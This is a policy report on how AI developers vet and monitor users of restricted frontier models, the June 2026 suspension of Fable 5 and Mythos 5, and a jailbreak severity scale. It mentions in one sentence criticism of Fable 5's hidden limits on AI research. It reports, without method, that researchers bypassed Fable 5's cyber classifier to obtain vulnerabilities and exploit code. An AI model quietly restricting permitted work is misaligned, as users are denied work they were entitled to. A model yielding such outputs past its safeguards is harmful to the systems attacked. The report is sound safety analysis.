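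OpenAI also considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". This standard is hard to reduce to the objective criteria OpenAI promised in April, because someone has to judge how much an applicant's work helps others. OpenAI says that buying a contract cannot guarantee access.

Since April, the two companies have partly reversed positions on access for individuals. An independent researcher admitted to Defense Access can use Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's newest restricted model, with some of its cyber safeguards relaxed. In Daybreak Blue, the same researcher gets fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but the standard safeguards still apply to GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra.

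### The life-science programs

The biology programs rely more on institutions. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is an application form for organizations, and the proposed research must fit the organization's mission. Approved uses include vaccine development, public health work and supervised teaching.

The organization is also responsible for its own people. It must have a misconduct policy with reporting channels, controls such as regular access reviews, and a named person who watches for insider threats. It must report suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours. These requirements probably suit biology better than cybersecurity, because experimental biologists usually work in laboratories with managers and safety officers, while many capable security researchers work alone.

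OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes a separate family of models for biologists, with two tiers. The Discovery tier covers everyday work such as reviewing literature, analyzing data and planning experiments. The Research tier covers frontier biology and includes a newer model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research, which only a limited number of organizations can use. Discovery members get an older model and stricter monitoring, which suggests that OpenAI watches users more closely when it has vetted them less.

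Companies apply for GPT-Rosalind under a business agreement. At US universities without an Enterprise agreement, the head of a laboratory applies, and approval does not extend to the rest of the university. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a route for select institutions that already have service agreements. For this route, OpenAI looks at biosafety and security controls. It concedes that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work.

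Anthropic's biology program came later than its cyber program. In August 2026 it offered laboratories a team subscription, described in *Expanding support for scientists*. To qualify, the head of the lab had to verify a post at an academic or nonprofit institution. Researchers anywhere could also apply for up to $50,000 in usage credits per project. These offers made the models cheaper to use but did not relax Fable 5's biology safeguards.

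By November, Anthropic was taking applications from biologists for its Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives access to advanced capabilities. The cyber program leaves the biology safeguards in place, so a vaccine maker that also wants to test its own network for weaknesses may need approval from both programs.

### What the checks select for

The programs combine several principles of selection, and each answers a different question about the applicant.

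Access could do more good when an applicant protects something important. This was the main principle behind Project Glasswing. The Cyber Verification Program gives importance much less weight, since a bug bounty hunter can join without being responsible for anything critical. However, importance is a poor guide to risk. A company with vital software may have careless employees, and it is an attractive target for thieves.

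The ability to keep access secure matters more at each higher tier. Physical keys and managed devices make it harder for an outsider to take over an account, but they don't stop a dishonest member who logs in properly.

Proof of identity makes people accountable. Someone who has shown a passport has more to lose from misuse than an anonymous user, and will find it harder to return under another name after a ban. A stated purpose is easy to invent, but it becomes useful when outside evidence supports it, such as an accreditation or written permission from the owner of the system the applicant wants to test.

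Monitoring is the only one of these principles that concerns what the user does with the model. It can reveal that someone has started using an approved hospital account to attack a bank. But it works only after the developer has granted access, and usually only if someone keeps a record.

### Two proposals for sorting access

Differential access is a 2025 strategy for giving cyber defenders an advantage over attackers. Under this strategy, the developer assesses how dangerous a model is and which defenders can use it securely and to the greatest benefit. The developer then promotes wide access to low-risk models, manages access to medium-risk models through tiers, and denies access to the most dangerous models to all but a few selected defenders.

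An illustrative version of the middle option has three tiers. The makers of operating systems and major security products get the full model with minimal safeguards. Startups, smaller security vendors and independent researchers get partial access. They could use it to write an exploit that proves a flaw is real, for example, but not to get a detailed plan for attacking a particular target. Everyone else gets the model with its ordinary safeguards.

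*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) starts by sorting AI systems, instead of users, into three tiers. Tier 1 is for learning and contains models of deliberately limited ability that anyone may use anonymously. Tier 2 is for research and development, and its users face more identity checks and monitoring as the models become more capable. Tier 3 contains models at or near the frontier, which only vetted organizations may use, and only for vetted purposes. Regulators or a standards body would run the tiers.

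To place a system, Toh and Jain score it from 1 to 3 on capability (C), autonomy (A), the consequences of failure in its field (D), and its intended use and demonstrated safety (S). The highest score decides the tier:

T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

Suppose a model of middling ability scores 2 on capability, but a company lets it act for days with authority to spend money. Its autonomy score would then probably be 3, which puts the whole system in Tier 3 however low its other scores are.

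The two proposals would admit different people to the strongest models.

| Applicant | Differential access | Toh and Jain's tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Independent vulnerability researcher | Partial access if trusted | Probably excluded, except to audit or test the AI system itself |
| Small water utility with weak security | Little direct access, but help through security products and services | Eligible if it can meet the requirements for identity, logging and accountability |
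| Aircraft manufacturer with a demanding engineering project | No special claim, unless the project concerns cyber defense | Eligible through its legitimate need |
| Ordinary customer who wants a frontier model for office work | Access to a version with strong safeguards | Probably excluded |

The last row affects by far the most people. Under differential access, safeguards can reduce a model's usable capabilities enough to make it suitable for the public. This is essentially how Anthropic justified selling Fable 5 to everyone while restricting Mythos 5. Under Toh and Jain's scheme, good safeguards can widen access within a tier, but a harmless purpose cannot move a system below the tier set by its capability. If regulators scored the underlying model, Fable 5 would belong in Tier 3 with Mythos 5.

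The real programs are closer to differential access, because they apply different safeguards to different users of the same model. This makes them more precise, but they depend heavily on judging each user correctly.

### Why a verified identity does not prove intent

An identity check can confirm who an applicant is and where they work, but people and their circumstances change. A penetration tester with genuine certificates may take a criminal job, an employee may fall out with their employer, and a blackmailer may pressure someone with a spotless record. Someone with bad intentions may also gain control of a verified account.

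Someone with an honest purpose can still make an illegitimate request. Testing the security of a web address is lawful if the owner has agreed and probably criminal otherwise. In-house red teams therefore have to confirm to Anthropic that someone with authority approves each test. Anthropic can act if that confirmation turns out to be false, but the confirmation doesn't show who owns the system a tester attacks six months later.

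OpenAI acknowledges in its application form for organizations, *Enterprise trusted access for cyber*, that identity and use-case checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse", and it uses them alongside its other safeguards. Background checks and insider-threat controls help because they cover conduct and opportunity, but they too depend mostly on what a person has already done.

### Monitoring and zero data retention

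Members' intent can change after approval, so developers want to watch how they use the models. But many business customers want zero data retention, which means the developer does not store their requests or the model's answers.

There are good reasons both for and against storing customers' requests. An attacker can split an operation into dozens of requests that each look harmless, so a reviewer may need days of records to see the pattern. But a security team's requests, taken together, can show which flaws in the customer's systems are still unrepaired. If the developer stores those requests for 30 days, a thief who breaks into the developer's systems could use them against the customer.

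In April, OpenAI warned that its more permissive models might come with limits on zero data retention, especially for customers who reach them through another company's platform, where OpenAI may know less about who is using the model and why. Projects with zero data retention generally need a system called Private Safety Processing to use GPT-6 Cyber through the API.

Anthropic requires members of its cyber program to accept data retention by default, but customers who already have an exemption can keep it for internal work. Amazon's cloud service Bedrock does not yet support human review of automated safety flags, so only organizations with an exemption can use the program there.

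Anthropic's planned solution, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, would run automated monitoring on records kept in the customer's cloud. Storing the records there would protect them from a breach at Anthropic. The monitoring would be less useful against a dishonest administrator at the customer if that person could alter or delete the records.

### How strict should the checks be?

Every check admits some people who intend harm and refuses some who don't. A calculation with invented numbers shows how large each group can be.

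Suppose 100,000 people apply and 0.5% of them are malicious. That makes 500 malicious applicants and 99,500 legitimate ones. If the checks stop 90% of the malicious applicants, 50 get in. If the checks also refuse 5% of the legitimate applicants, they wrongly turn away 4,975 people.

More than nine in ten of the people refused are therefore legitimate, even though the check is quite accurate. Malicious applicants are so rare that they account for far fewer refusals than the small share of legitimate applicants refused by mistake, so a refusal on its own is weak evidence that someone is dangerous.

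The developer can make the check looser or stricter:

| Check | Malicious applicants stopped | Legitimate applicants refused | Malicious users who enter | Legitimate people refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 70% | 1% | 150 | 995 |
| Standard | 90% | 5% | 50 | 4,975 |
| Strict | 98% | 20% | 10 | 19,900 |

The standard check keeps out 100 more malicious users than the loose one, but also 3,980 more legitimate people, or about 40 for each malicious user stopped. The strict check keeps out only 40 more malicious users than the standard one, along with another 14,925 legitimate people, or about 373 for each. The malicious users who are easiest to identify are caught first, so to stop each additional one, the developer has to turn away more and more people who merely look suspicious.

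On these numbers, the strict check is worthwhile if an average malicious user would do more than 373 times as much harm as an average legitimate user would do good. A ratio that high is implausible for a tool that sorts security alerts but quite plausible for one that can attack a power grid. A single check would be too strict for the alert tool or too loose for the power grid tool, which is a good reason to have several tiers.

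The calculation assumes that everyone applies once. In practice, legitimate applicants can reapply with better documents, which reduces the harm of wrongly refusing them. Attackers can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, an attacker who applied five times under different false identities would have a 41% chance of getting in.

Monitoring can improve on the standard check without turning more people away at the start. Suppose it later catches 80% of the 50 malicious users and wrongly cuts off 0.1% of the 94,525 legitimate ones. Ten malicious users then remain, as with the strict check, but only about 5,070 legitimate people are refused or cut off, instead of 19,900. However, the 40 who are caught had access for a while and keep what they got from it.

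## Why is access taken away, and what happened when Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were switched off?

Developers withdraw access because a user has broken the rules, a safeguard has failed, a capability has proved more dangerous than they thought, a government has ordered it, or computing capacity has run short. Each reason needs its own evidence, and developers can usually take a narrower step than switching a model off.

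| Ground | Evidence it needs | Narrower step |
|---|---|---|
| A safeguard fails | A bypass that other testers can reproduce, and a comparison of its results with what weaker public models produce | Retrain the classifier, or send the affected kind of request to a fallback model |
| A user breaks the rules | Records of that user's conduct, read by a person | Warn, limit or remove that user |
| A capability proves more dangerous than thought | New test results or real attacks that exceed earlier estimates | Move that capability to a higher access tier |
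| A government orders it | A valid legal power, and a risk that the order would reduce | Limit the order to particular users, countries or functions |
| Capacity runs short | Demand above what the servers can handle | Ration use or raise the price |

Lack of capacity is the weakest reason for a full suspension, because a developer can almost always ration access instead. When Fable 5 returned in July, all subscribers could use up to half of their weekly usage limit on it until July 7, and after that they needed usage credits.

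When access is withdrawn for rule-breaking, it is hard to identify the right users. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method Anthropic has used since June. After each answer, an automatic instruction has Claude assess the conversation and note any harmful request, the kind of harm, whether it refused, and how urgently a person should look. On Fable 5, this method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

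At that rate, a million harmless conversations would produce about 10,000 false flags, so a flag is a better reason to review an account than to close it. The 78% figure measures agreement with another automated system, so it doesn't account for misuse that both systems miss. Still, the method has found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed.

A developer may also learn that an unchanged model is more dangerous than it had thought, for instance because testers gave the model more time. With a hosted model, narrowing access is usually enough, since a classifier can block one capability and leave the rest available. A full suspension is easier to justify when attacks are already under way or when the developer cannot tell dangerous requests from harmless ones.

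In June 2026, a reported safeguard failure led to a government order, and the order took both of Anthropic's newest models away from everyone.

### From the launch to the directive

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. In the month before, it had moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on Fable 5's safeguards.

The cybersecurity classifiers sort requests into four groups. They should block prohibited uses, such as ransomware, which help attackers far more than defenders. They should also block high-risk dual-use work, such as developing exploits. Professional testers do this work every day, but it looks the same as an attack. Anthropic expects the classifiers to allow much low-risk dual-use work, such as finding flaws that other models can already find, but still block a large fraction of it. They should allow benign work, such as debugging.

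Blocking requests that are probably harmless creates what Anthropic calls a safety margin. Someone who slightly fools the classifier gets answers only to requests within this margin, and those answers are unlikely to do damage. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It calls a jailbreak minor if it reaches only the margin, narrow if it unlocks one harmful behavior, and universal if it unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviors.

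Soon after the launch, researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards. Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities for them and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service, so it stood to lose from a suspension. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Amazon executives and reviewers at the National Security Agency (NSA) raised concerns with the government. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that officials asked Anthropic to pull Fable 5 voluntarily and that Amodei resisted.

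The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday, June 12, in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get an individually approved license before providing either model to any other country or to any "foreign person" anywhere, as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known US use of export controls to regulate a particular frontier model, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

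### Why Anthropic cut off everyone

The export rules define a foreign person as an individual who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, or an organization incorporated elsewhere. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the country, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. It took effect immediately, which left no time to set up nationality checks.

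Even a passport check on every account holder would have missed some foreign users. Greenberg Traurig pointed out that people also reach a model indirectly, through company software or automated agents that send it requests. An American retailer might hold the account while a foreign programmer on its staff uses the model without logging in to Anthropic's website.

Anthropic therefore disabled both models for all customers and kept its other models running, so people could switch to Opus 4.8. This was probably the only safe way to comply that evening. With a week's notice, Anthropic might have kept some service going for US organizations that could vouch for their staff. Two weeks later, it restored Mythos 5 to a group of US organizations in roughly this way.

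### The government's reasons

Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The Commerce Department cited a rule on military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that it did not explain which of those uses the models made possible. The ban also applied to people from every foreign country, not only the countries covered by the rule.

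More broadly, officials feared that hostile actors would jailbreak the models. They also worried about diversion, the export-control term for a product reaching someone who was not supposed to have it. On June 30, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the capabilities of the most advanced AI models to nuclear weapons, Sobhan reported.

Officials had a reasonable case for acting before they knew all the facts. Three days after the launch, they had a report that Fable 5's safeguards could fail, but they did not yet know how badly. If the bypass had unlocked everything Mythos 5 could do, attackers could have collected working exploits every day. A government can reverse a suspension, but no later order could have taken back those exploits.

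But this argument applies only to Fable 5. Mythos 5 never had the cybersecurity safeguards that the Amazon researchers bypassed, so a jailbreak gives its vetted users little they don't already have. Commerce may have included Mythos 5 because it feared diversion through a foreign partner, but that is a different concern and needs its own evidence.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic complied and objected on the same day. It said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow potential jailbreak. It also said that the demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without any bypass. It disagreed with recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" on these grounds. It argued that every developer's safeguards have gaps like this, so the same standard would stop almost all new releases. It accepted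 that a government should be able to block unsafe models but considered this process unfair.

Anthropic reported more detailed results on June 30. It said that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could all identify the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report. Every model it tested could also reproduce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller and older models.

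This is strong evidence that the reported results gave attackers nothing new. Anyone who has the Amazon report can repeat the comparison, which matters because Anthropic had a lot to gain from the outcome. If a Chinese model can do the same work, barring foreigners from Fable 5 does not keep that ability from them.

The comparison is weaker evidence of what a determined attacker could have got from Fable 5 with the same technique. Anthropic said the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos-class models, but outsiders have only the company's statement as evidence.

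The exploit code is also awkward for Anthropic, which first mentioned it in its June 30 account. Its June 12 statement had mentioned only the discovery of flaws. Anthropic described the whole episode as a borderline case involving routine defensive work, but its list of what the classifiers should stop, published after Fable 5 returned, includes exploit development among the high-risk activities. So the safeguard had probably failed at something it was meant to do, even if the failure was harmless.

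### Was the order lawful?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to one company that it now needs a license for a particular transaction. For foreigners inside the United States, the order relied on the concept of a deemed export, in which the law can treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's home country.

Answering a prompt probably does not count as a release. A user of Fable 5 never sees its weights or source code. Harvard Law Review cites a 2016 rule in which the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, explained that potential access to a technology is not a release of it. The bureau has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls.

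The government's best answer is probably that access gives away some of the underlying technology if a foreign laboratory can train its own model on Fable 5's answers, a technique called distillation. But the deemed export rules exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. It would be odd to treat the chance of laborious copying as a release for an AI model but not for ordinary software.

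Another approach, suggested by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, is to treat an individual answer as controlled technology if someone needs it to develop a controlled item. This would avoid the question of whether anything was released, since the user plainly receives the answer. But Commerce restricted the models as a whole and named no controlled items.

The company Legion Legaltech sued the government on June 23. Members of Congress also had questions. Representative Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) called the order a "significant new application" of these powers. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was required, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

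The order's legal basis was therefore uncertain, as well as its factual basis, but this does not show that the models were safe.

### How access came back

More than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected publicly that the ban was hampering defensive work. On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to over 100 US companies and federal agencies, after the bureau decided that "appropriate safeguards" were in place.

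The version with fewer safeguards therefore returned first. This makes sense if the government mainly cared about who was using the models, because it could review a list of 100 organizations but not millions of Fable 5 customers. It also shows that Commerce could accept a narrower restriction than the one it imposed on June 12.

Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and customers got their access back. In a letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick tied the decision to Anthropic's commitments to detect and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for releasing current and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

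Anthropic also offered the government more than it had before the suspension. Officials would get earlier access to new models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research.

Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services worldwide on July 1. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait for those platforms to restore it. Many earlier users of Mythos 5, including the international partners in Project Glasswing, still had no access to it, and Anthropic was working with the government to extend access to them.

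### What the new classifier fixed

While the models were offline, Anthropic trained a new classifier on the behavior described in the Amazon report. It blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, according to Anthropic, the model may give some information, but too little to help an attacker. However, the new classifier also produces more false alarms.

The 99% figure applies to one known technique. Training a classifier to recognize an attack is much easier when you have examples of it, so the figure is weak evidence about new jailbreaks.

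The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the safeguards from before and after the change. Anthropic reports that the center's researchers agreed both sets were "extraordinarily strong", even though their own department had ordered the suspension. If they thought the original safeguards were already that strong, the new classifier can hardly have been what made Fable 5 safe enough to sell. It may have mattered more as a way for both sides to settle the dispute.

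Independent testing in July was also favorable. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the AI safety research organization FAR.AI measured what it would cost to jailbreak four leading models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It estimated that a universal jailbreak would cost an attacker at least $14,000 for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but less than $300 for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

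FAR.AI published these results after Fable 5 had returned with its new classifier, so they don't directly measure the safeguards in place on June 12. They also concern universal jailbreaks, while the Amazon researchers found a narrow one. And $14,000 is not much money for a criminal gang or a government. Still, the results suggest that Commerce withdrew one of the better-protected models on the market.

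A narrower step was probably available in June. Anthropic already sent flagged requests to Opus 4.8, and at launch it had blocked almost all biology queries on Fable 5. It could have done the same for nearly everything related to software security while it trained the new classifier. This would have hurt programmers, and a few disguised requests might have slipped through, but people using Fable 5 to draft contracts or analyze sales figures could have kept using it.

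### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

In June, developers and governments had no shared way to tell a trivial jailbreak from a dangerous one. Anthropic began drafting a shared severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published an early version after Fable 5 returned. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS, has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it.

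A reviewer scores the jailbreak on four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models. The top score of 4 is for results at the level of an expert, or results that greatly speed up experts' work, with severe consequences if someone misuses them. Unreliable results lower the score, because the attacker still needs the expertise to pick out the good ones.
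- Breadth is the number of different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack. This concerns skill in using AI models, whereas capability gain concerns skill in hacking.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score, and one that a trusted researcher has kept confidential gets 0.

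If the capability gain is 0, the reviewer stops there and assigns CJS-0. Otherwise the reviewer adds up the four scores to get a provisional level. The reviewer may not lower that level but may raise it, for example if there is no quick fix, or if a narrow technique has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in a common piece of logging software. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else knew of it would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would be CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw and attackers can find it without the model.

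### How the Amazon report would score

The scores below are the author's own application of the draft scale to the published facts, not an official rating.

| Criterion | Score for the June report | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | In Anthropic's tests, weaker public models reproduced the results |
| Breadth | Low, but above 0 | The technique revealed more than one vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | Uncertain | There was exploit code for one flaw, but no published evidence of a working attack on a real target |
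| Discoverability | Low at first, then rising | The findings began with a few researchers and officials, and the suspension drew attention to them |

The June report rates CJS-0 because of the first row alone. The other three rows would count only if officials had evidence that the technique could also find flaws that public models can't. With a capability gain of 1, all four scores would be added together, and an easy, well-known technique could then reach a much higher level. A small disagreement about capability gain can therefore change the rating a lot.

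This gives a lot of power to whoever runs the comparison. In June that was mainly Anthropic, which had the most to gain from a score of zero. If officials want to rely on the scale, they need to test other models themselves, and quickly. Judging by the published facts, a day or two of such testing might have shown that the Amazon findings were not urgent.

If a careless company releases a powerful hacking model with no safeguards, jailbreaks of everyone else's models get lower scores on the scale because they add less to what attackers already have. The lower scores are right for deciding whether withdrawing one particular model would help. But a long run of CJS-0 ratings could mean that the world has become more dangerous, and a government that looked only at the ratings would miss this.

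A jailbreak's severity rating also does not determine what to do about it. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple a power grid, Anthropic promises to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity. The draft does not set a severity level at which a government should take a model off the market.

### What became of the scale

Anthropic opened a channel for outsiders to report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It pays nothing, but researchers don't have to sign a confidentiality agreement. They may publish their findings after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same technique to other developers. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* praises this openness but criticizes the channel for leaving out other dangers, such as chemical and biological weapons. Most laboratories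 exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programs, so a researcher who finds one may have nowhere to report it.

In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading AI developers, proposed its own jailbreak rating system. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026), the system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of Anthropic's four criteria. It is based on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams have long used to decide which software flaws to fix first.

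Within five months the idea had gone from one company's draft to an industry proposal. A shared scale would make it harder for a developer to play down its own jailbreaks, because others could check the score against the same criteria. But the scale was still only a proposal, and Commerce remained free to reimpose its controls for its own reasons.

### Restricted findings in cryptography

In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic faced a different problem. They wanted to contain knowledge their research had already produced. Both had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank payments, private messages and passwords, and had told the US government.

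Digg (2026), in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, relayed a New York Times report that the NSA had asked both companies to pause this research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies announced no pause. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on December 5, they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

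*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research. Goldwasser wrote that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If others are likely to find the same weaknesses, a pause mostly delays defenders.

This resembles Anthropic's argument in June, but it rests on a forecast. Anthropic could run the other models and show that they produced the same results, whereas nobody can test whether a foreign laboratory will find a particular weakness next year. Still, rivals have caught up quickly enough in cybersecurity to make it plausible.

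Goldwasser's position is compatible with keeping a finding secret for a while. A software company can often repair a flaw in days, but replacing a widely used encryption method can take years because so many systems depend on it. That is a reason to keep the details of an attack secret for longer, and also to warn the people who maintain those systems early so that they can begin replacing the method before someone else finds the weakness.

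The new safeguards could also hinder cryptographers, who test a new encryption method by trying to break it. A classifier may not be able to distinguish their attempts from a criminal's, so they may need the kind of verified access that penetration testers already have.

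## Who has a legitimate claim when access changes?

Almost any change in access leaves someone worse off, but that person has a claim only if another party owes them something. In disputes about AI models, people base these claims on six grounds.

- A contract entitles a customer to what both sides agreed, though the terms may also let the developer change or suspend the service.
- A promise can create an obligation outside any contract. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it told subscribers it would communicate any changes to their access ahead of time.
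- A developer invites reliance when it encourages people to build on a model, even if it never says how long the model will last.
- Need can give a claim to someone who would suffer serious harm without access, whether or not the developer has ever dealt with them.
- Equal treatment requires a developer or government that serves one person to serve another in the same position, unless it has a good reason not to.
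- Third parties can claim protection from what users might do with a model, and also from the flaws that users could have repaired with it.

These grounds call for different remedies. A refund settles most contract disputes, but it doesn't help a patient whose hospital records were stolen.

### Legitimate expectations in philosophy and law

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls argues that people who take part in just institutions acquire claims on one another under public rules. If someone has followed the rules and done their share, the others are "bound to meet his legitimate expectations". If a developer publishes fair conditions for access to Mythos 5 and a testing firm meets them, the firm can demand what those conditions offer. Having skilled staff does not by itself give the firm a claim.

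Few real institutions are fully just, and it is unclear what Rawls's account implies for the rest. The philosopher Allen Buchanan read Rawls as holding that only just institutions can create legitimate expectations, and that an expectation stops being legitimate once the institution becomes unjust. Rawls never stated this outright, as Alexander Brown notes in *A Theory of Legitimate Expectations*. The view would also be harsh, because if Anthropic chose the first Glasswing partners unfairly, even a partner that had kept every rule could have no legitimate expectations of the company.

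Brown bases legitimacy on responsibility instead. On this account, a legitimate expectation is partly a prediction and partly a demand. For example, a resident may expect both that a government agency will open its storm shelters and that it should. The demand is justified if the agency had responsibility for the decision and the resident credibly believes that the agency caused the prediction. The agency then has a prima facie obligation to open the shelters, which a strong enough reason can override. In a separate summary of this work, Brown argues that agencies should have leeway to disappoint people for the public good, as long as they pay adequate compensation.

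Brown also questions the view that only laws can justify such expectations, since people reasonably rely on customs too. In June, users of Fable 5 relied on the custom that a tool either does what someone asks or tells them it won't. Fortune (2026) reported that critics of the model's hidden limits on AI research felt Anthropic had undermined this basic expectation. Users could reasonably hold it without finding it in a contract.

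English courts enforce some legitimate expectations against public bodies. The leading case concerned Pamela Coughlan, who had been severely disabled in a road accident. In 1993 she and seven other patients moved from a hospital to Mardon House because the health authority promised it would be their "home for life". Five years later the authority decided to close it for financial reasons. The Court of Appeal ruled against the authority because, as Legal Action Group's *R v North and East Devon Health Authority ex p Coughlan* summarizes the ruling, it had not taken full account of the expectation or shown that a public interest overrode it. It mattered that the promise was clear, that the authority had made it to a handful of people, and that keeping it would mainly cost money.

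A later case shows the limits of such promises. A disabled man argued that his local council had promised to move him to a new care facility and meet his needs there, whatever they were. According to The National Archives' *Lindley, R (on the application of) v Tameside Metropolitan Borough Council*, the court had to decide whether the council had made such a promise and whether breaking it would be so unfair as to amount to an abuse of power. He lost, and Law Gazette's *Social Welfare* reports that he had not relied on the assurances to his detriment and that the council had learned more about his needs since giving them. An AI developer that discovers a new danger in a model resembles the council, while one that has merely found a more profitable use for its servers is more like the health authority.

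### Does a doctrine for governments fit a private company?

The case for extending the doctrine of legitimate expectation to AI companies starts with unequal power. *Legitimate Expectation* (2001), a commentary on Coughlan's case, treats redressing the inequality of power between citizen and state as central to public law. A small security firm is in a similarly weak position when it deals with Anthropic or OpenAI. The AI company writes the conditions, judges the application and can reverse its decision, and at most a few other companies offer anything comparable. Some of these decisions are also partly public, since Anthropic reviews applications for its top cyber tier with the US government. Brown writes only about government agencies, but the central reason for the doctrine, that one party led another to expect something, applies equally to companies.

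There are also good reasons to treat companies differently. A health authority holds its powers for the public's benefit, while a company may generally choose its customers and pursue its own interests. Coughlan could not switch to another health authority, but a Fable 5 customer could switch to GPT-5.5. Businesses can also negotiate contracts that guarantee service or compensation. If courts added such guarantees afterward, customers who chose a cheap plan without them would get them for free. Developers might respond by announcing fewer of their plans, making it harder for everyone to prepare.

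A court should probably not order a company to run a model for life, but a company that encourages people to depend on a model can still morally owe them something when it lets them down. American contract law already recognizes a version of this obligation. Courts can enforce some promises without a full contract if the person who made the promise should have foreseen that others would rely on it and enforcement is needed to avoid injustice.

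The June suspension fits Brown's account badly because two parties shared the responsibility. Anthropic had led people to expect access to Fable 5, but the Commerce Department, which had never promised it to anyone, forced the suspension. Each could blame the other, so customers could suffer a real loss with nobody clearly obliged to remedy it. Anthropic has no such excuse for changes it made on its own, such as those to its subscriptions and data retention.

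### Kaplow's case against protecting reliance

People who know that someone will cover their losses may take too few precautions. Louis Kaplow (1986) made this argument about changes in government policy in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*. He holds that uncertainty about government action resembles other business risks in many ways. Nobody normally compensates a company whose customers change their tastes, and the prospect of bearing that loss encourages it to prepare.

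According to Adler's *Legal Transitions*, Kaplow argued mainly that compensation weakens people's incentive to anticipate desirable changes and that they can often insure against the remaining risk. His argument applies only to desirable changes, so it does not excuse an arbitrary suspension.

Suppose a startup can build its product on Fable 5 alone or pay extra to keep a second model ready, and there is a 10% chance (an invented figure) that it will lose access to Fable 5.

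| Design | Result if access continues | Result if access ends | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 alone | Gain of $100,000 | Loss of $300,000 | Gain of $60,000 |
| Fable 5 with a backup | Gain of $80,000 | Gain of $80,000 | Gain of $80,000 |

Without compensation, the startup does better on average with the backup. But if Anthropic promised to cover any loss, the startup would get $100,000 either way by relying on Fable 5 alone. It would drop the backup, and Anthropic would pay $400,000 one time in ten, or $40,000 on average. Together they would be $20,000 worse off on average than if the startup had kept the backup.

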